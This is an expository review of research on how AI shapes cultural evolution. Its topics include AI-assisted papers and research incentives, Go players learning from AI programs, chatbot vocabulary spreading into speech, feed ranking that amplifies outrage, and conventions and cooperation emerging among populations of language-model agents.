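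The surge fits the model's prediction that low-effort, careless papers multiply where publications are rewarded, but it happened too fast for the model's main mechanism, in which students learn a lab's methods and then found their own labs. A simulated lab lasts about 100 steps, so the 730,000 steps that replication took to reach its peak amount to some 7,300 lab lifetimes. The steps do not correspond to years, but students can hardly have learned a method, graduated and founded labs between 2021 and 2024. People must have copied the template from one another or adopted it deliberately. Some of the papers may come from paper mills, businesses that write papers for sale and certainly respond to incentives, but Spick and colleagues cannot distinguish these papers from those of individuals using AI on their own. The surge is therefore good evidence that judging researchers by publication counts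 rewards such papers, but weak evidence that selection acts on people who ignore the counts.

Not all the extra papers are bad. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. Afterwards, these authors posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints, depending on the archive, than similar authors who had not adopted AI. Scholars with Asian names gained most, probably because writing in English had taken them more time. The study cannot show that AI caused the increase, since people may start using it when they have more to write. Its data also end in June 2024, before much more capable models arrived.

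Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI has made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) argues that making papers easier to produce lets weaker researchers imitate stronger ones.

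Reviewers may respond in ways that make this worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who produce either exploratory work or work designed for acceptance, and reviewers who check papers either carefully or superficially. More papers designed for acceptance mean more work for reviewers, so more of them check superficially, which makes such papers more rewarding to produce. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which careful review and exploratory work sustain each other, and one in which superficial review and work designed for acceptance do.

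AI could also make careful research faster, but in Smaldino and McElreath's model that would not remove the publishing advantage of low-effort labs. Even if effort took no time, a lab with an effort of 1 would publish more than five times as many papers as a lab with an effort of 75, because it would still get more positive results.

### Changing the rules

The model gives a clear reason to doubt that appeals to individual scientists will work. Suppose a campaign persuades 90 per cent of labs to work with an effort of 75 while the rest stay at 15, and labs start new labs in proportion to the number of papers they publish. The low-effort labs publish about 2.5 times as much, so their share rises from 10 to 22 per cent in one academic generation and to 82 per cent in four.

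Smaldino and colleagues tested changes to funding and publishing rules in a model where labs need grants to do research. Giving grants to the labs with the most papers led to runaway growth in false findings. Awarding grants by lottery slowed this growth, but the final result was no better. Excluding labs with poor methods from the lottery did work. Even when it excluded only labs with false positive rates above 30 per cent, this lottery often cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery. Better peer review and the publication of negative results mostly improved the published literature rather than the labs' methods, unless funders also rewarded rigour. The model leaves out the extra time that careful work takes, so it probably overstates how well these reforms would work.

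A funder also has to measure rigour, and labs could learn to satisfy that measure too. Checking what researchers did, as well as what they wrote, may help. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI research systems in which reading only the manuscript detected problems with 54 per cent accuracy. Access to records of the work raised accuracy to 82 per cent. In their own model, half-hearted reform may fail, but even temporary support for careful review can have a lasting effect if it moves enough authors and reviewers past the tipping point.

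Persuasion still matters when it reaches the people who make the rules. Smaldino and McElreath consider it vital to change attitudes about how to assess scientists. A researcher who works more carefully improves one lab and may lose the next job to someone faster, but a hiring committee that reads candidates' papers instead of counting them changes whose methods the next generation of students learn.

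## Go strategies and chatbot wording passed from AI to people

In the cases so far, people have mostly learned from other people. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue that machines now change all three processes that cultural evolution depends on. Machines add to variation when they produce new game strategies, pictures or scientific results. They change transmission when people learn from chatbots trained on human writing, and selection when algorithms rank what people see.

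This framework fits almost any effect of AI, so it predicts little by itself. For example, it doesn't predict whether AI will make culture more or less varied. Evidence from the board game Go suggests more variety, while evidence from writing mostly suggests less.

### New moves in Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol. It had trained partly by playing against itself, and it made moves that experts found bizarre. A later version learned without any human games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives that version a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which compares players by their chances of beating each other, while no human has passed 3,900. Strong free programs came out in 2017, and players began to study with them.

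Shin, Kim and colleagues studied how AI changed human play by examining 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move played and after the best move available. The smaller the difference, the better the move. By this measure, the quality of play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

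The researchers measured novelty by how early in a game the players reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the record had played before. This point had been coming later and later as the record grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The new moves were also better than before. Before superhuman AI, the move that made a game new gave a chance of winning about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves did. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, as other moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

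Rote memorisation of the programs' moves is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in human play. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, which come after nearly every game has departed from all earlier ones. Human play still looked about as novel when the researchers added to the record 600,000 AI moves dated just before the change. However, players may have memorised a program's second choice or a pattern that works in many positions.

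A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* gives better evidence than the timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Intention had a lot to do with this change. Players studied with the programs to win, and they learned from the results of their games which ideas worked.

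### When people keep what a machine found

Go professionals can consult the programs whenever they study, so their games cannot show whether people would keep a machine's ideas without access to it. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested this with 177 people in 1,600 chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's route through a small network, then chose eight moves, each of which gained or lost points. People tend to reject routes that include a large loss, even when a larger gain lies beyond it. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency. The researchers tuned it to perform about as well as a person and did not reveal which players were algorithms.

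In networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person who came right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored 13 points more, which could be chance, and after that the benefit disappeared. When scores were equal, people copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people. They did not know whether they were copying a person or the algorithm, so they must have been reacting to the moves themselves. The better strategy disappeared because people had a content bias against moves with visible losses.

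A later experiment gave people more help. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each. It could earn up to 2,650 points, compared with 2,000 for always taking the best immediate reward. The machines found it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then watched and repeated that player's moves on four networks.

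Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people still used it in the final generation, three generations after people last learned directly from a machine. In each generation, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of players could describe the strategy in writing. They also applied it to networks they had never seen, so they had learned more than a sequence of moves.

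Being able to choose a teacher probably helped the strategy survive. About 87 per cent of players picked the highest scorer available, and by the end everyone's line of teachers led back to a machine. Suppose a learner has a 40 per cent chance of picking up the strategy from someone who knows it. In a chain with one person per generation, the strategy survives four handovers less than 3 per cent of the time. If eight people learn in each generation, all from teachers who know it, the chance that nobody picks it up is under 2 per cent per generation. However, the second experiment also used a different task and had players repeat the moves they had watched, so comparing the two experiments cannot show how much the choice of teacher contributed.

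Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy lasts if people rarely find it on their own, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. They varied these conditions only in simulations. In pilot studies, people found the easier strategies without help and could not learn the harder ones, so the researchers chose a task of intermediate difficulty. The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but it does not show how many real discoveries meet these conditions.

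### Words that chatbots favour

A word can spread without anyone seeing an advantage in it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "delve" and several other words that the chatbot overused became much more common in academic writing. Chatbots may have written the text, so the increase does not show that people had adopted these words. According to figures collected in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

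Unscripted speech is a better test. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous conversation. They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining words that the chatbot did not favour, weighted so that their combined trend matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than estimated (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their estimates. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

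*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. On average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more common, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent. The small rise in synonyms makes a change of topic a less likely explanation, but the AI words may already have been becoming fashionable. "Align", one of the few words with a statistically significant rise of its own, may have spread because technology podcasts now discuss AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

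To rule out ordinary language change, Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use particular synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the participants then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words without meaning to, but the test came after a three-minute break, so it doesn't show how long they keep them.

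Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell in science and technology episodes to 15 per cent below the estimate. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided it once it became known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. So people seem to have adopted "delve" without noticing and dropped it partly on purpose. Dropping it was easy because English has many synonyms for it, but a habit that saves time would be harder to give up.

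### Whether AI suggestions make writers more alike

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments which found that AI makes people's essays, stories and ideas more alike. In one, ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this across cultures. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, out of a maximum of 1. Suggestions also made texts within each country more alike, but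 by less.

When writing with AI, Indians moved further towards Americans' unaided style than Americans moved towards theirs. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings, and to leave out the details of worship that those writing without it included. Even in the emails, a program correctly guessed the writer's country 83 per cent of the time without AI and 60 per cent with it.

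Because participants were randomly assigned, ordinary language change cannot explain these differences. But AI suggestions made up about half of the Indian participants' text, so much of the similarity may come from the AI's words. The study does not show whether people would keep writing this way without the suggestions. It also compared thousands of pairs of texts, but only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the significance tests imply.

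AI may influence what people argue as well as how they write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI shifted the views and judgements people expressed. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined traces of authors' native languages in academic abstracts. The traces were already weaker in abstracts written after chatbots arrived, and they weakened further when the researchers had an AI rewrite the text. The paper treats the effect of this rewriting as an upper limit, since not every author uses AI and few would have it rewrite everything.

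It is harder to tell whether whole websites have become more uniform. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar the lists are. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on the forum site Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter and then stopped, which was enough to create most of the apparent change. When they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still got 81 per cent of the effect. The effect disappeared once they controlled for length. This is less of a problem for Agarwal and colleagues, whose groups wrote texts of similar length, but it is a good reason to doubt claims about entire websites.

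### One model and millions of learners

A teacher who influences a few hundred pupils makes them more alike without affecting other schools, but a chatbot can influence people in every school at once. This reduces differences between groups more than differences between individuals, because individuals keep developing their own habits, while nothing comparable restores the differences between groups.

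Suppose we can measure writing style on a single scale. The variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so Fₛₜ, the share of variation that lies between groups, is 0.2. In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the style of the same AI model, which multiplies both variances by 0.81. Personal experience and copying errors then add 0.38 to the variance within groups. With no other influences, the figures change as follows:

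| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Variance within groups | 4.00 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| Fₛₜ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After 20 rounds, people still differ about half as much as before, but we can infer almost nothing about someone's style from their group. Conformity to local habits would slow this process, and people could also use different AI models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a model in which shared assistants can drive diversity to low levels, but assistants that adapt to each author can preserve it.

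Relying on one model also gives its accidental quirks more influence. When people learn from thousands of different teachers, the teachers' quirks largely cancel out. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, dominated the market for about 18 months, so little offset its frequent use of "delve".

### When AI replaces people's own effort

Losing variation could also slow the improvement of skills. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model a group of N people who all try to learn from its most skilled member. A learner typically falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a few learners surpass the teacher. The best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. Skill therefore changes in each generation by about

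Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The model compares two ways of using AI. People who use it as a complement ask for guidance but do most of the work themselves, while people who use it as a substitute leave most of the work to the AI. Both uses reduce errors and spread, and substitution reduces them more. With 1,000 people and the paper's main example, the formula gives these results:

| | Typical shortfall (α) | Spread (β) | Average learner compared with teacher | Group's gain per generation |
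|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

People who substitute AI for their own effort come closest to matching the teacher, so others copy them. Once everyone substitutes AI, the group improves half as fast because it produces fewer exceptional learners. Nobody intends the slowdown, and each person who switches gets better results at first. In simulations that began with a tenth of people using AI, the group that used it to complement their own effort overtook the substituting group after 18 generations.

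The result depends on how much variation AI removes. With these values of α, β and N, substitution slows progress if the percentage cut in spread is more than about 0.27 times the percentage cut in errors. Some skills are so hard to learn that accuracy matters more. If α is 3 and β is 0.3, the group's skill falls by 0.75 a generation without AI. An AI that halved the errors and cut the spread by a tenth would turn this into a gain of 0.52.

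The model also assumes that AI only helps people imitate the best person. In Go, however, the programs played better than any human teacher, and people's moves became more novel. The model therefore applies better to AI that finishes people's work for them than to AI that shows them something new. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support.

### Whether competition between groups would correct this

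Zhong and colleagues suggest that cultural group selection could favour using AI as a complement. They tested this by simulating 1,000 people in three groups: one without AI, one with a few people using it as a complement, and one with a few using it as a substitute. People could copy the AI habits of anyone they met who was more skilled. Substitution took over when everyone mixed freely, but when people met mostly members of their own group, the group using AI as a complement had time to pull ahead, and the others eventually copied it.

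This worked reliably only when more than about 90 per cent of encounters were set to be within the group. The rest were with people drawn from all three groups, so fewer than about 7 per cent of all encounters were with outsiders, and few writers or programmers are that isolated.

Real groups are also unlikely to start out so different. The simulation gives each group its own way of using AI, but if every group adopts the same tools and uses them similarly, selection between groups has few differences to act on. The substituting group also does better at first, so people who compare the groups in the early generations will copy the wrong one. Even if a "generation" of learning took only a year, they might have to wait 18 years for the advantage to reverse, and AI could change completely in that time. Competition between groups is therefore a weak safeguard unless something else keeps the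 groups apart.

People could create such boundaries on purpose. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving the boundaries between organisations, building specialised models and training them on more varied data. Rules about when people may use AI could also help. Professional Go players, for example, can study with a program as long as they like but must choose their own moves during a match.

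## Social media feeds that choose what people copy

The ranking algorithm behind a social media feed determines which of other people's posts a user sees first, or at all, but unlike a chatbot, it usually writes nothing for people to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that such systems still affect which cultural variants last, even though they add none of their own. Researchers have followed one such variant, the public expression of moral outrage, through much of this process. Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

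### From predicted clicks to a norm

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A much simplified score would be

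score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

where P is a predicted probability and engineers choose the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose a calm post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while an outraged post has chances of 4 and 3 per cent. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10, the outraged post scores 0.34 and the calm one 0.15. The outraged post ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than half as much as a like, although nothing in the formula mentions outrage.

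Let p be the share of posts that express outrage, and suppose the algorithm shows each of them k times as often as a calm post. Outrage then makes up a share s of what people see:

s = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

Now suppose that in each round a fraction m of users adopt the style of a random post from their feed, while the rest carry on as before. Then

p′ = p + m(s − p) = p + m(k − 1)p(1 − p)/(1 + (k − 1)p)

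While outrage is rare, this formula is almost the same as the one for content bias, with B = m(k − 1). These users have no preference for outrage and copy at random from what they see, but the population changes as if they preferred it. With m = 0.05 and k = 1.2 (invented figures), outrage grows from 10 per cent of posts to half in about 230 rounds, or less than five years if a round lasts a week.

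Ranking also affects what seems normal. If 40 per cent of posts express outrage and k is 2, outrage makes up 57 per cent of what people see, so users with a conformist bias would copy a minority, mistaking it for the majority. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked people on Twitter how outraged they were when they posted, and found that readers overestimated their outrage. In experiments, this mistake also led people to believe that norms of communication were more hostile than they were.

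Prestige bias also becomes less reliable. According to an article in Scientific American, people can fake prestige on social media, which makes it a poorer guide to who is worth copying.

### What likes teach

The best-known evidence that likes and shares teach people to express outrage comes from a 2021 paper, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane. A program trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified which of the collected tweets expressed outrage.

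People expressed more outrage on the day after their outraged tweets had earned more likes and shares. Doubling this feedback predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outraged tweets. The researchers argue that this small effect could add up over time and across a network. That is possible, but comparing one day with the next cannot show that it happens. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience liked.

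Two experiments, each with 120 people, tested cause and effect. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to earn likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for everyone. Most participants whose feed had been three-quarters outrage chose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before they had received any likes, while most of those with a neutral feed chose a neutral tweet. Both groups chose outrage more often as they received likes, and the neutral-feed group changed faster because it had more to learn.

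The experiments separate learning a norm by watching others from learning it by trying something and seeing how others react. Ranking can influence both, because posts that more people see also tend to collect more likes. However, participants had an incentive to earn likes, so the experiments show that people can learn to post outrage this way, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life. The study also measured what people posted, and people can post outrage without feeling it.

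### What engagement ranking promotes

Outrage tends to attract engagement. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) combined the available studies in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* and found that each additional moral-emotional word made a message about 12 per cent more likely to be shared. But this does not show what a ranking algorithm contributes, since users might see emotional posts because they follow emotional people.

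Milli and colleagues separated the two in an audit of Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
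|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Users' choices of whom to follow cannot explain these differences. Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, so it can't have been simply giving them the politics they wanted. Yet earlier tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking.

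Ranking by what users say they want would fix only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users with such feeds might see less outrage and still learn that outrage at their opponents is normal. Choosing the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two equally largely avoided this, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

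### Experiments that changed the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes affect the people who see them. They had 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

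People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group reported about five points less anger out of 100 and the second about five points more, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Engagement did not change significantly either. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that hostility always attracts attention.

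In a longer experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election, following 9,386 desktop users for up to six months. Across all five rankings, an index of dislike between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

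One of the five rankings promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage. It reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that promoted constructive posts without demoting outrage had no significant effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Across the five rankings, the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

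The rankings seem likely to have a small effect on hostility between parties. All five moved the index in the same direction, by about as much as Piccardi and colleagues found. Still, with ten main outcomes, one weak positive result would not be surprising even if the rankings had no effect.

Both experiments changed some users' feeds while almost everyone else kept writing for the existing algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians, journalists and other prominent users would adapt. That is plausible, but these users might adapt by imitating whatever the new ranking measures, as researchers can when they are judged by publication counts.

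### From seeing to valuing

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that a feed can have lasting effects. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to keep their feed set to either algorithmic or chronological for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed.

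Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on participants who had been using it. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, a chronological feed likewise did not change people's political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts they still see after they turn it off. In their study, people who switched to the algorithm did follow more conservative activists. However, the people who lost the algorithm and those who gained it had originally chosen different feeds, so they may also differ in how easily a feed influences them.

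None of this shows a lasting change in values. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other party, whether the algorithm was turned on or off. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues, but the seven-week study was too short to test this. Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after their experiment, and Stray and colleagues ran their last survey while the new rankings were still in place. Neither study shows what effects would remain a year after people's feeds returned to normal.

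Long-term trends do not settle the question either. Moral language increased faster on Twitter and Reddit than in traditional media between 2012 and 2023, according to research cited in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026). Ranking could have caused this, but so could likes alone, or a change in who used the sites. Americans' dislike of the opposing party has been rising for about four decades, since well before social media feeds existed. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, some evidence that it shifts their opinions a little, and weak evidence that it changes what they value, as slow value drift would require.

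### Who chooses the norm

Engineers choose what the algorithm maximises, and users choose what to post, often because they are sincerely angry. The public can become more outraged without either group wanting it to. Brady and colleagues note that a company that only wants engagement can still encourage outrage, because outrage attracts engagement. Similarly, the managers who bred tamer bison were trying to keep them wild.

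The difference is that a company can change its ranking formula fairly easily. In the example above, engineers could put the calm post first by making a reply count for less than half as much as a like. The process is still cultural selection whatever the engineers know, because outraged posts reach more potential learners. But if a company learns that its formula promotes outrage and keeps it, the company has accepted the norm as a side effect. Selection then depends on the company's decision, though still not on what users intend.

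Outsiders can seldom tell from a feed which of these is happening. Gauthier and colleagues found that X promoted conservative posts under Elon Musk's ownership. They also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. Musk may have wanted X to promote conservative posts, but engagement alone might explain both findings. The two algorithms could also have favoured such posts for different reasons.

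The experiments would only partly support a company's claim that competition leaves it no choice. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Even a third of a minute may matter to a company with billions of users. Still, X apparently could have reduced hostility a little without people spending less time on it, at least among desktop users.

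### Selection among algorithms

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes recommender algorithms as products of culture that now also filter it. Companies select these algorithms by testing different versions on random groups of users and keeping those that bring people back. Users take part in this selection whenever they scroll or leave, usually without knowing that they are comparing anything. Twitter's algorithm made readers both happier and angrier, although Milli and colleagues had expected such tests to favour feeds that made people happier and less angry, since people would presumably return to a pleasant feed.

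People can also choose an algorithm deliberately. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But most people seem to keep the feed they are given. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants used X's default algorithmic feed. The 24 per cent on the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have been to college.

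Opting out of the algorithmic feed may protect the people who do it, since the participants whose opinions moved were those the researchers switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. It does much less to change the norm. Someone who picks a calmer feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the default one, and those people still get likes for outrage from everyone else. Unless many users switch together, the default feed, which the company chooses, has the most influence over which posts succeed.

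## Conventions and norms in populations of language models

Researchers have built populations made up entirely of language models, and a few large ones have formed outside laboratories. Each member, called an agent, is a model with its own instructions and record of recent events. Agents read one another's text and can pick up names, wording and strategies from it, so cultural evolution might occur among them without people. This is hard to establish, because people write the instructions and the models have learned from human writing.

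### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had models play the naming game, which earlier experimenters had used with people. At each step a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five interactions, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

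Matches are rare at first. In a version with only two letters, agents that matched in their first interaction repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents using a slightly more common letter therefore match more often, so more of them keep it. In three of the four models tested, whole groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, although the scoring rewarded only matches between pairs.

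If chance alone decided the winner, each letter should win equally often, but some won far more often than others. With the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 had no significant preference at the start (50.8 per cent chose M), but by the third interaction 56.3 per cent chose M. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing single agents with no history would not reveal this bias.

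The researchers then added agents that always played a different letter from the one the group had settled on. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority.

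These models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the game with twelve open-weight models, ten of which usually formed a convention. But the agents negotiated little and agreed mainly because they already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time but took roughly twice as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list at every interaction, so this objection applies less to their result. The minority needed to overturn a convention again varied widely, from 20 per cent to more than 40. One model formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore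 weak evidence about other models or prompts.

Group size also affects which convention wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up to the original experiment, measured how likely models were to choose each of two words and used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Either word could win in small groups, but above a threshold, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, the same word won every time, much as a weak content bias prevails over chance in a large human population.

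*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a regularity with only one possible outcome is not a norm, because similar communities can settle on different norms. By this definition, the same game produces a norm in a small group but not in a large one, where only one outcome is possible. Cultural group selection would also have no differences to act on among large groups running the same model.

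### Generosity and selection

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a norm that, unlike adopting a name, requires agents to give something up. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them may give units away, and the recipients receive double the amount given. No pair meets twice, so agents can benefit from giving only through their reputation. Donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round. After each game, the richer half survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for ten generations.

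Cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then crashed. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Cooperation may be unable to grow when first-generation giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to be sure.

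When agents could spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's, Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended somewhat richer, while Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent and ended much poorer. Bin Tareaf found a similar problem in a different game. The option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine models, although it usually raises them among people.

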